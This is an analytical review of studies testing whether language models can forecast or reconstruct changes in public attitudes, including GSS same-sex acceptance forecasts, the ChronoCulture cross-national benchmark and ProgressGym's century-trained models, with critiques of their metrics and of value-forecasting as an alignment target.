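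A researcher's hindsight can also affect the results. Ghenis chose his questions when it was already known how the answers had later changed, and all of them had changed to some extent. He did not systematically test attitudes that stayed stable, and he notes that this may make the language models look better than they are.

### From interviews to the web

The 2024 figure is itself uncertain because the GSS changed how it collects answers. Until 2020 it relied on face-to-face interviews. The 2021 wave combined web, telephone and in-person responses during the pandemic, and Ghenis describes the 2022 and 2024 waves as mainly web surveys. People may answer more candidly on a screen than in front of an interviewer, and a new method can also change who takes part. The response rate in 2021 was 17%, according to Kim and Lee, compared with an average of 72% over the survey's history. NORC, the research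 centre that runs the survey, has not published a way to convert answers between methods, so Ghenis made no correction.

The change of method cannot explain the whole drop if the 2022 and 2024 waves were both mainly web surveys, because acceptance fell from 61% to 55% between them. The change of method casts more doubt on the earlier rise. Between 2018 and 2021, acceptance jumped from 62% to 76% among Democrats but fell slightly among independents and Republicans. A jump within one party, in a wave that few people answered, may partly reflect which Democrats took part. If the 2021 figure was too high, opinion may have been nearly flat from 2018 (57%) to 2024 (55%). Persistence would then also have started from a value that was too high, but GPT-4o added another 7 points to it.

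Some of the decline after 2021 is probably real. It appeared in every party and age group, including a 10-point fall among people under 30, and Project Implicit's volunteers became less accepting in the same years. Cohort replacement would have pushed the average up, since younger Americans were more accepting in both waves. Not all socially liberal attitudes fell, though, as support for abortion for any reason rose from 56% to 60%.

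The drop should also be compared with ordinary differences between surveys. Kim and Lee matched GSS questions with questions in other national surveys from the same year, using software to judge whether two questions measured the same thing. The shares differed by 11 points on average. Part of this gap must come from wording and imperfect matches, but it shows how much a forecast's score can depend on which survey it is scored against.

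*Simulating Values* reports a much larger fall of 17 points, from 72% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. The preprint gives 61% for 2022, so this larger fall appears to be based on an inconsistent figure.

### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, so its errors do not show how a current one would perform. But published tests of newer models mostly measure how well they reproduce present answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave language models the age, sex, race, education, region and politics of GSS respondents from 2016 to 2024 and asked for the respondents' answers. None of the models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same characteristics, and all did worse than simple statistical models trained on the survey.

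The models also exaggerated how far group membership determines opinion. Politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but as much as 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The models made gaps between groups two to four times too large, which would distort forecasts of the effect of cohort replacement. In the earlier example of two generations swapping shares, a model that doubled the gap between them would forecast a rise of 16 points instead of 8. Chen and colleagues found that larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

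In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked a more recent model, GPT-5.4, and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. This study also concerns present preferences, and the title of *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) suggests that models that describe differences between countries well may describe change over time badly.

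Some newer work studies change over time, but only over past years. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained models on answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict the next wave. The American data cover 23 groups defined by sex, age, education and income, with 2017 as the target year. The prompt includes the group's previous answer, and one version adds events from the years between the waves. Across the American and Chinese data, training improved accuracy by up to 31% over the untrained baseline on questions the models had seen in training. However, the target year is well before the models' training ended, so leakage is possible. The target is also each group's most common answer, which can stay the same while many people change their minds, so the natural comparison is a forecast that copies the previous answer. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation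 with LLMs?* (2026) uses a survey that followed the same Americans from 1986 to 2019, a period that is also in the past for any recent model.

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) rules out this kind of leakage because its researchers registered their plan and recorded the model's predictions before the 2026 answers existed. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, respondents' characteristics and answers from a 2025 survey. Because the horizon is only about a year and the questions are new, the study tests how well a model predicts answers to new questions rather than how well it follows a trend. The same procedure would work for a longer forecast, but the researchers would have to wait longer for the outcome.

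### Forecasts as a target for alignment

Ghenis developed these tests as part of a proposal for AI alignment. He builds on Danaher's *Axiological Futurism*, which argues that scholars should study the future of values systematically, and adds that forecasts of values can be scored. *Simulating Values* proposes that researchers train models on decades of surveys and check their forecasts against later answers. If the models did well, researchers would use them to project what people would value after long reflection and without material scarcity, and developers would use the projection as the target for AI systems. The projection would be a distribution over value systems, and an AI system would favour actions that many of them support and be cautious where they conflict.

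The step from survey forecasts to reflective values is the weak point. Ghenis supports it by noting that in 2024, 67% of the richest quarter accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest. He suggests that greater abundance could shift values in the same direction, but concedes that education or city life might explain the gap. The chapter presents the historical tests as what separates the proposal from philosophical speculation, but in the preprint Ghenis argues that short-term reversals are largely irrelevant to the long-run question. If forecasters can dismiss a missed reversal as noise, a failed test counts much less against the method. A forecast of values under abundance and reflection is as untestable as a forecast of coherent extrapolated volition.

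Ghenis's long-range forecasts also look overconfident. GPT-4o's raw 80% intervals contained only 59% of the 2024 outcomes. He widened the intervals by 21% to fit those outcomes, so the same outcomes cannot independently test the correction. For same-sex relations, the adjusted interval is 18 points wide in 2030 and only 22 points wide in 2100. The interval for marijuana in 2100 extends to 103%, above the possible maximum of 100%.

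Even a perfect forecast would not settle what an AI system should do. Suppose GPT-4o had correctly predicted the fall in acceptance to 55%. The method would have succeeded, but the prediction would not have given AI systems a reason to treat gay people worse in 2024. It would take a separate moral or political argument to show that people's future support for a view makes it right or gives it authority over people today.

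Ghenis accepts this. In the preprint, he calls the 2024 result cautionary and says that forecasts should inform democratic deliberation rather than determine alignment targets. He would not allow a forecast to be used to override people's explicit current preferences without a democratic mandate. This position is more defensible than the chapter's, which is that the forecast itself may be the most responsible target available, but it also gives the forecast a smaller role. People would still have to decide through deliberation which future conditions to assume and how much weight to give predicted values against present ones. Ghenis recognises that these are political choices.

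In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) also object to the data. They call alignment "empirical" when its target is observed human behaviour and "prescriptive" when its target comes from axioms stated in advance. They oppose building observed behaviour into a model before deployment because the observations have biases that more data will not remove. The people who respond may differ from those who refuse, survey questions may measure a value badly, and respondents may tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. People may also change in response to the systems trained on them.

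Their argument also applies to forecasts, though it does not address them specifically. Researchers score forecasts against later surveys, so a model can be rewarded for reproducing a survey's errors. In 2021, for example, the response rate was 17%, and a model that predicted that year's survey result exactly would have scored perfectly even if the people who answered were unlike the rest of the country.

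Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their alternative with transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. People often break this rule in experiments although they endorse it, so a system that copies their choices would copy their mistakes. A prescriptive system could instead ask people about some pairs and infer the rest from the rule. This makes preferences consistent, but a person who accepts same-sex relations and one who condemns them can both satisfy transitivity. To choose between their views, a developer would need further axioms and some way to justify them.

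Their experimental evidence also depends on human judgment. They compared two methods of generating text with the language model GPT2-XL. The first scored higher on similarity to human writing, and the second scored higher on a measure built from predefined criteria. Human evaluators judged the second method's text more coherent, 66% to 34%. The result is a warning against imitating human output, but the experiment still used observed human preferences to decide which measure was better.

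## Language models and recorded attitude change in 72 countries

The General Social Survey covers only the United States, but other surveys have recorded changes in attitudes around the world. For *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) compiled 10,360 pairs of survey results, each giving the answers to the same question in the same country at two dates. The 408 questions and 72 countries come from the World Values Survey, which runs in waves several years apart, and the International Social Survey Programme, which returns to topics such as religion and family about once a decade. They then asked six language models to estimate the answers at each date. The surveys run from 1985 to 2022, so the models were not forecasting and may have had the benefit of hindsight.

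### Measuring change on an ordered scale

Saha and colleagues gave each model the country, the year, the question and the possible answers, and asked what percentage of people would choose each answer. The prompts for the two dates differ only in the year.

Asking only for the most common answer, as Pi and colleagues did, would be simpler but would miss most changes. In 1996, 70.1% of Bangladeshi respondents called army rule a "very bad" way of governing their country. By 2018 only 38.9% did, but that was still the most common answer. The most common answer can also change when opinion has barely moved. Between 1987 and 1992, Americans' most common description of the conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs switched from "not very strong" to "strong", although no answer's share moved by more than 5 points. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs in which opinion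 shifted, and changed in 8.5% of the stable pairs.

The normalised Wasserstein distance uses all the answers and takes their order into account. Let F(j) be the cumulative share, meaning the share of people who chose answer j or any answer before it. For a question with n answers, the distance between two sets of results is

W = ( |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + … + |F₁(n−1) − F₂(n−1)| ) / (n − 1).

For the Bangladeshi question, in percentages:

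| Is army rule good or bad? | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative 1996 | Cumulative 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 75.6 points, or 0.756. Dividing by three, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, gives W ≈ 0.25. This is optimal transport along a line. People would have to move at least three-quarters of a step on average to turn the 1996 answers into those of 2018. W is 0 when the results are identical and 1 when everyone moves from one end of the scale to the other.

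Saha and colleagues call a pair stable if its two results differ by at most 0.03. Two random samples of 500 people from the same population typically differ by about 0.016 and rarely by much more than 0.03, so shifts below that limit may be sampling noise.

### The knowledge filter

A model may give a wrong estimate for Bangladesh in 1996 because it knows little about the country, rather than because it can't track change. To separate these two causes, Saha and colleagues also asked every question without specifying a year. They compared each undated estimate with the closest survey result for that country from any year, and kept the 75% of question–country combinations with the smallest differences. They ranked combinations only against others with the same number of survey years, because more years give more chances of a close match. They applied this filter separately for each model, which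 left 7,767 pairs.

The filter makes the models look more accurate, since it uses the survey results to choose the questions. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, came within 0.10 of the survey at both dates in 65% of stable pairs with the filter and 49% without it. Its accuracy falls as the shifts get larger, with or without the filter.

### Estimates for two dates

The table gives the range across the six models, which also include GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.

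| | Stable | Moderate shift | Strong shift | Very strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded shift (W) | up to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 or more |
| Pairs before filtering | 2,607 | 5,535 | 1,828 | 390 |
| Both estimates within 0.10 of the survey | 54–80% | 44–66% | 23–37% | 10–20% |
| The same, with the undated estimate used for both dates | 64–88% | 48–68% | 16–25% | 0% |
| Same estimate for both dates | – | 16–56% | 12–46% | 10–33% |
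| Estimated shift ÷ recorded shift (median, if estimates differ) | – | 0.60–0.95 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Agreement in direction (median, if estimates differ) | – | 0.21–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.84–0.92 |

For stable and moderate pairs, which make up 79% of the benchmark, a model did better if it ignored the date and repeated its undated estimate. This comparison favours the undated estimates, because the filter selects questions on which they were close to at least one survey result. For very strong shifts, an undated estimate could not be within 0.10 of both survey results, because the results are more than 0.20 apart.

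In 80 to 87% of the pairs with at least a moderate shift, both of a model's estimates were closer to one year's survey result than to the other's. Each estimate was closer to its own year's result in only 9 to 15% of these pairs. This measure can be too harsh, because it also penalises errors in the overall level. Suppose support for a policy rises from 40% to 50%, and a model estimates a rise from 52% to 62%. The estimated change is exactly right, but both estimates are closer to the later survey result.

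Comparing the estimated and recorded changes directly avoids this problem, and the models also fall short on this measure. Even for very strong shifts, the models gave exactly the same answer for both dates in 10 to 33% of pairs. When their answers differed, the estimated shift was typically 26 to 40% as large as the recorded one. GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the six, gave identical answers least often, but many of the changes it estimated were tiny.

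The models estimated the direction of shifts better than their size. Saha and colleagues measure direction by the cosine between the recorded and estimated changes in the cumulative shares, which is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the Bangladeshi example, the recorded changes are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points. A model that estimated changes of 4, 10 and 10 points would score almost exactly 1 on direction, even though its estimates were only about a third of the recorded changes. The typical model behaved roughly this way for strong and very strong shifts.

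The models appear to capture a smaller fraction of the change as shifts grow, partly because the table leaves out pairs with identical estimates. When Saha and colleagues counted those pairs as zero, the median for Llama-3.3-70B was about 0.3 for moderate, strong and very strong shifts. The models also wrongly indicated change in 30 to 36% of stable pairs, where their two estimates differed by more than 0.03.

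### The date of an undated answer

A user who names no year probably wants to know what people think now. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) concluded that models reflect contemporary opinion best. They compared models' answers to 75 questions with the last three waves of the World Values Survey, measuring agreement as 1 − W, and found the highest agreement with the latest wave. The prompts appear to have named neither a country nor a year. The comparison covers only five to eight countries per model, chosen because the model matched their answers in the latest wave about as well as a worldwide average did. This choice biases the result towards the latest wave.

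The preference for recent opinion is weak when the country is named and many more countries are included. Saha and colleagues found that undated estimates were closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48% of cases. When a question had just two survey years, Llama-3.3-70B's estimates were closer to the newer survey 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* helps reconcile the two results. It uses the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes calculated from ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The researchers compared the positions of 40 countries since about 1999 with those given by four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Averaged over the countries that had moved, the models' undated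 positions were closest to the latest survey wave, as in the study by Liu and colleagues. But the latest wave was the closest match for only 36% of individual countries with Claude, and about 57% with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus.

The closest wave was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest survey. Random error alone would produce a lag, because the closest wave can be older than the latest survey but never newer, so the lag does not mean that the models describe one particular year in the past. Picking a wave at random for each country would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for the four models.

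Naming the year made little difference in either study. In ChronoCulture, it improved 20 to 44% of the estimates and worsened a similar share. The knowledge filter again biases the comparison against prompts that name a year. For Llama-3.3-70B, naming the older year raised the average error by 0.008 with the standard filter, but by almost nothing without it. Naming the older year helped most where attitudes had shifted very strongly, reducing the error by 0.03 to 0.05 in all six models, while naming the newer year had almost no effect in those cases. In the map study, naming the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01, but a prompt without a year already points to roughly the same period.

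### Topics, regions and the general trend

The models' success with large shifts depended on the topic. In the International Social Survey Programme data, they got both dates right for 40% of strong and very strong shifts on family, compared with 20% on social inequality. In the World Values Survey, the figure was 30% for gender roles and family and 17% for democracy and political engagement. The models did well on stable pairs about democracy and political engagement, getting both dates right in 71% of them, a higher share than for almost any other topic in that survey.

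The models' accuracy on the direction of change differed even more between topics. When family attitudes had shifted a lot and the models' estimates for the two dates differed, the estimates moved in the right direction 94% of the time. For democracy, social inequality and work, they did so only 45 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

Accuracy on large shifts also differed widely between regions. On stable questions in the World Values Survey, the models were about equally accurate for Western countries (71%), the Middle East and North Africa (72%) and sub-Saharan Africa (73%). On large shifts, accuracy fell to 35%, 16% and 19% respectively. Shifts in the Middle East and North Africa were somewhat larger than in the West, which may explain part of the difference. But accuracy was also only 16% for South and Southeast Asia, where shifts were closer in size to those in the West. In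 the International Social Survey Programme, the regional gap was much smaller, with accuracy of 30% for Western countries and 23 to 29% for the other regions with enough data.

One possible explanation is that the models assume societies become more secular and liberal. That assumption would often give the right direction for attitudes to family life, especially in Western countries, but it is little help in predicting whether Bangladeshis will become more supportive of army rule. ChronoCulture does not test this explanation directly, but *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* comes close. Nearly all of its 40 countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could score well by moving every country that way. The researchers therefore checked whether each model's movements matched the periods in which a country had actually changed, and compared that match with the one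 they got after shuffling the model's movements between periods. If a model has learned only the general trend, shuffling should not make the match worse.

Shuffling clearly worsened the match for Gemini and slightly for Claude, but not significantly for GPT-5.5 or Qwen. Only Gemini's result held in every version of the test. Among countries with four surveys, which give a more informative test, GPT-5.5 also captured some of the timing. Some of the models therefore capture particular histories, but only weakly. The models also understated change here. In the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, they captured a median of 45 to 68% of the change.

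Reversals are harder to predict for a model that follows a trend. Six of the countries reversed direction sharply at some point. The predicted path made a similarly sharp turn at the right wave in seven of the 24 combinations of country and model. It also covered at least half the real distance around the turn in only four: Japan with Claude and GPT-5.5, Indonesia with GPT-5.5, and Jordan with Gemini.

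### From recorded change to future change

These results are a reason not to trust a language model's answer about what people will think in 2035. If a model gives nearly the same answer for 1996 and 2018, its answer for 2035 may be little more than the answer it gives when no year is specified. That would resemble a persistence forecast, except that nobody could say which year's opinion was being carried forward.

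A real persistence forecast, which repeats the older survey's result, would also be hard to beat. Llama-3.3-70B came within 0.10 of the newer survey's result in 65.5% of its pairs. Persistence would have done so in 77% of the same pairs, often over a gap of two decades or more. GPT-5.4 would do about as well as persistence. The comparison is not quite fair to the models because they did not see the older results, but a forecaster usually would have them.

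The tests provide less evidence about how a model behaves when it has earlier data. In the General Social Survey test, GPT-4o received six past percentages and predicted too much change. The fact that a model understates past change therefore does not show how it will err when it forecasts from a series of figures.

Understating change is also easier to justify in a forecast than in a description of the past. Suppose support for a policy has a 70% chance of rising by 10 points and a 30% chance of falling by 10. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is a rise of 4 points, so even an ideal forecaster will usually understate the change that follows. A model with the relevant knowledge has no reason to hedge this way about a change already on record.

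It is unclear whether the models lack this knowledge or merely fail to use it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* notes that a model may store information about past values even if naming a year in the prompt does not bring it out. Neither study trained a model to track attitudes over time. Saha and colleagues suggest training on text from different periods, or directly on the changes between survey results. Models trained separately on text from each century take the first idea furthest, because the date determines their training data instead of appearing in the prompt.

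The second idea would need a temporal holdout, for example with a 2012 cutoff. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey had not come out when Saha and colleagues wrote, so it could also serve as a test if forecasters recorded their predictions before its release.

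## Models trained on nine centuries of text

A series of models, each trained on text from a single period, could reach much further back than any survey. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a series for the 13th to the 21st century and used it to compare ways of keeping an AI system aligned with changing values. They worry about "value lock-in", in which AI systems learn the moral beliefs of their time and repeat them to so many users that the beliefs become harder to revise. They propose "progress alignment", in which AI systems learn from history how moral beliefs change and anticipate the next change.

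### The corpus

The corpus contains 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, drawn from four collections and almost all in English. The shares in the table are calculated from the number and average length of the documents.

| Collection | Years | Documents | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 1221–2011 | 3,130 | 2.5% |
| Early English Books Online | 1473–1865 | 60,221 | 18% |
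| Pile of Law (legal and administrative texts) | 1710–2022 | 1,752,484 | 69% |
| Internet Archive | 1770–2010 | 13,319 | 11% |

Qiu and colleagues sorted the documents into centuries by year of creation. They dropped documents without a usable year and used the midpoint when a catalogue gave only a range of years. Simple filters then removed about 15% of the characters, mainly library descriptions and garbled scans. They then passed the text in chunks through Mistral-7B, a modern language model, with instructions to correct scanning errors, delete additions by modern editors and translate older English into modern English.

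### The historical models and their values

The historical models are versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each century, Qiu and colleagues further trained a copy of each size on that century's text, which gave eighteen models. They then taught the models to follow instructions with about 3,000 pairs of questions and answers. GPT-4 had picked these from existing collections as "timeless" and "value-neutral", meaning the exchange could have happened at any time in the past millennium between people of any belief.

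The historical models stand in for the people of their century, so they are called human models below. To measure their values, Qiu and colleagues took 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and expanded them to 5,104 with new wordings and scenarios. One question on loyalty asks whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. The questions cover 19 dimensions:

- five basic moral rules, such as not killing
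- five social rules, such as not deceiving
- five moral concerns (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity)
- four worldviews (traditional, modern, postmodern and integrated)

A model's score on a dimension adds up, over the relevant questions, the probability that it picks the answer favouring that dimension, averaged over different wordings. The 19 scores form a vector φ. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

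cos(φ, φ′) = φ · φ′ / (|φ| |φ′|).

Sums of probabilities cannot be negative, so even models with opposite priorities can have a high cosine similarity. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) have a cosine of 0.85.

### Three tasks

Each task moves forward one century at a time. At every step, the algorithm under test has that century's human model choose between two answers to each question, and trains an AI model on the choices. The software then scores the result. By default, the AI model starts as a copy of the first human model, according to *Examinee*, a page of PKU-Alignment's documentation for the software.

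**PG-Follow** tests whether the AI model keeps up with current values. If s_n is the human model of century n and θ_n the AI model after training on it, the score is

U = Σ_n cos(φ(s_n), φ(θ_n)).

The maximum is 8.

**PG-Predict** uses the same steps but is meant to reward foresight. Its score is

U = Σ_n Σ_m max_{k≥m} cos(φ(s_k), φ(θ_n)).

For each century m, the inner sum adds up the AI model's greatest similarity to that century or any later one. If the model's similarities to three successive centuries are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the inner sum is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. If they are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 instead, it is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. A model therefore scores higher for resembling a later century than for resembling an earlier one. The paper gives 45 as the maximum, but the printed formula would allow more, so the implementation probably leaves out some terms.

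This score doesn't measure forecasting very well. The 21st century belongs to every set of "later" centuries, so a model that had 21st-century values from the start and learned nothing would get the maximum score. A model that predicted each next century perfectly would score lower, because its values in the early steps would differ from those of the 21st century.

**PG-Coevolve** also models the AI model's influence on people. After the AI model has trained on human preferences, a simulated human model trains on the answers of the next century's human model, which represents the course of history, and then on the AI model's answers. The score has the same form as in PG-Predict but applies to the simulated human model, and it falls if the AI model slows that model's progress. The AI model learns preferences from the historical sequence in the paper's pseudocode, but from the simulated human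 model in the software documentation, PKU-Alignment's *Judge*. Only in the documented version does the AI model learn from simulated people it has already influenced.

### Following and extrapolating

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of algorithm. Let ω_n be the preferences of century n, each recorded as +1 if the human model prefers the first of two answers and −1 if it prefers the second. Let A(θ, ω) be the result of training model θ on preferences ω with a standard alignment method. For A, they used both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preferences without a separate reward model.

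A lifelong algorithm trains on the current preferences at every step. The iterative variant continues from the previous AI model, and the independent variant returns to the starting model θ₀:

θ_n = A(θ_{n−1}, ω_n) or θ_n = A(θ₀, ω_n).

As a way of anticipating later centuries, this is a persistence forecast. An extrapolative algorithm replaces ω_n with a projection of the preferences K centuries ahead:

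θ_n = A(θ_{n−1}, ω̃_{n+K}) or θ_n = A(θ₀, ω̃_{n+K}).

The projection also has an order M, which the paper defines in two inconsistent ways. Its main formula is ∇^M ω̃ = 0, where ∇ω is the change from one century to the next and ∇²ω is the change in that change. Under this formula, M = 1 means nothing changes, which is persistence again, and M = 2 continues a straight line. In its appendix, the paper instead fits a polynomial of degree M to the last M + 1 centuries, so M = 1 gives a straight line and M = 2 a parabola. A footnote equates the lifelong algorithms with order zero, which supports the polynomial version.

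Suppose that a value scores 40, 50 and 56 out of 100 in three successive periods. It rose by 10 and then by 6. Persistence repeats 56. A linear projection adds 6 in every further period. A second-order projection assumes that the change keeps shrinking by 4, so the next changes are +2, −2 and −6. After h periods, the three projections are

56, 56 + 6h and 56 + 4h − 2h².

| Periods ahead | Persistence | Linear | Second-order |
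|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 62 | 58 |
| 2 | 56 | 68 | 56 |
| 3 | 56 | 74 | 50 |
| 5 | 56 | 86 | 26 |
| 8 | 56 | 104 | −40 |

One period ahead, the projections differ by at most 6 points. Five periods ahead, they differ by 60, and after eight periods both the linear and second-order projections are outside the scale. The second-order projection predicts a collapse, although the three scores show only a slowing rise.

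Higher-order projections also magnify measurement error. Two periods ahead, the linear projection is 3y₃ − 2y₂ and the second-order projection is 6y₃ − 8y₂ + 3y₁, where y₁ to y₃ are the three scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the resulting forecast error has a standard deviation of 2 points for persistence, about 7 for the linear projection and about 21 for the second-order projection.

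Recording preferences as +1 or −1 makes the problem worse. Suppose people preferred answer B two centuries ago, but preferred answer A one century ago and still prefer it now. The parabola gives 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, a strong preference for B. The algorithm handles strong preferences by copying the example up to five times, so it would train the AI model on five copies of a preference people had already abandoned.

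### Results

In the table, K and M are the forecasting steps and the order. Higher scores are better.

| Algorithm | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong, independent | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| Extrapolative (K = 1, M = 1), iterative | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| Extrapolative (K = 1, M = 1), independent | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
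| Extrapolative (K = 2, M = 2), iterative | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
| Extrapolative (K = 2, M = 2), independent | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

A lifelong algorithm that made no forecast scored highest in PG-Predict, the task meant to reward foresight. It beat the best extrapolative algorithm by only 0.36 points out of 45. With DPO, both scores fell each time K and M increased.

With RLHF, extrapolation two centuries ahead did best in both tasks, and in PG-Predict it beat the better lifelong variant by 6.2 points. But RLHF sometimes damaged the AI model so badly that it could no longer answer questions, and those rounds counted as zero. The RLHF scores may therefore reflect which runs broke down rather than forecast accuracy.

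Extrapolation had its best result on PG-Coevolve. With DPO, extrapolating two centuries ahead scored 38.96, while the lifelong algorithm scored 36.65. The highest score with RLHF was 38.65, from a lifelong algorithm. Both extrapolative algorithms failed to finish the task with RLHF.

The paper gives no error bars, so nobody can tell whether a gap of 2 points is more than chance. Its two definitions of the projection give some idea of how large the noise could be. If the main formula is the one used, extrapolation with M = 1 trains on exactly the same data as the lifelong algorithm, and the rise from 4.28 to 6.24 in the independent RLHF runs would be pure noise. The paper also gives no score for an unchanged AI model, so it is unclear how much of the 7.03 out of 8 comes from successful following and how much from the similarity of the human models to one another.

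Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They used only the smaller models because they lacked computing power. They suggest that extrapolation with M = 1 may have performed poorly because moral progress is complicated. The amplified measurement error is a simpler explanation for the decline with DPO, and it would apply even if values had changed linearly.

### From old text to what people valued

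The surviving books and legal documents record the views only of people who could write and get into print, and models can learn only from the texts that someone kept and digitised. A change in the kinds of documents can also look like a change in values. Besides the questionnaire, Qiu and colleagues measured five themes directly in the corpus. GPT-4 rated a sample of texts, and a simpler statistical model extended the ratings to the rest. Religion peaked in the 16th century and dropped sharply after the 17th, which they connect with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But part of the drop may come from the legal collection, which begins in 1710 and supplies more than two-thirds of all the text, because court documents have fewer occasions to mention God than religious books do.

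The ratings for religion are also least reliable after the drop. The statistical model's R², the share of variation it explains, was 0.80 for the 16th century but −0.05 for the 19th and −0.20 for the 21st. A negative value means guessing the same value every time would have been more accurate. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the changing mix of sources may bias their results, and suggest reweighting it. But reweighting can't represent groups that left no text or balance sources in centuries that have only one.

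The earliest human models have this problem. Before 1473, the only source is Project Gutenberg, whose 3,130 documents cover eight centuries. The paper's sample for 1269, a story about St Francis, is in modern English and opens with a transcriber's note about italics. The values in such a text may belong partly to its translator.

The shortage is also why Qiu and colleagues had to start from a modern model. By a common rule of thumb, training a model from scratch takes about 20 tokens, or word pieces, for each parameter. At four characters per token, all the Gutenberg text from every century would be enough to train a model of about 12 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth the size of the smaller Llama 3 model.

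All the human models started from Llama 3, so they had already learned from modern text before they were trained on text from their own century. In the paper's sample output, the 13th-century model describes the relation between God and the king in terms of what people believe "in many monarchies", as a modern encyclopaedia might. Rewriting by Mistral-7B adds a second modern influence. Qiu and colleagues tuned the training settings to bring out historical values as strongly as possible, and later trained a second set of models, but they still list the models' limited ability to reflect historical value trends as a weakness. If modern text makes the values of all nine models more alike, the real changes between centuries will look smaller than they were. That would favour persistence, and extrapolation would mostly extend noise.

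Even perfect models of humans would allow few tests of a forecasting algorithm. Fitting a parabola takes three centuries of data, so nine centuries allow only five forecasts two centuries ahead, and consecutive forecasts would use some of the same data. Qiu and colleagues recognise that there is only one historical trajectory and propose adding realistic synthetic ones. These would give an algorithm more examples, but they would follow whatever rules of change the researchers had built into them.

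The framework also assumes that later values are better, since the score in two of the three tasks rises as values approach those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because it assumes nothing about which values will win, but by its standard, the rise in bias that Project Implicit recorded after 2020 would count as progress. Abolition, their main example of moral progress, is convincing because there are moral arguments against slavery, not because it came later.

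New moral ideas are also hard to forecast, a problem Qiu and colleagues describe as fundamental. Extrapolation can strengthen or weaken a preference already in the data, but it cannot introduce a concept that nobody has yet expressed. The questionnaire has the same limit, because its designers removed questions that depend on a particular time. Qiu and colleagues suggest combining the historical data with AI systems that reason about moral philosophy.

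### Models with a real cutoff date

Other researchers avoid the influence of a modern base model by training from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. The researchers removed later additions such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses.

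One test of the cutoff measured how surprising short descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 were to the model. For models trained on historical text, descriptions of events after the cutoff were more surprising, whereas for the modern Llama-3.1-8B, surprise varied little with the date of the event. Less obvious leaks of later information can remain after such training. A model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff correctly named the American president of 1936, and one trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

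Later knowledge can also enter a model when developers teach it to follow instructions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) shows formally that a forecast is free of leakage only if the text from both stages of training predates the cutoff. ProgressGym's human models meet this condition at neither stage. Luo and colleagues built their model's training answers from pre-1913 passages, and each answer could use only words from its passage and a short list of function words. Claude, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and human reviewers checked them for later knowledge.

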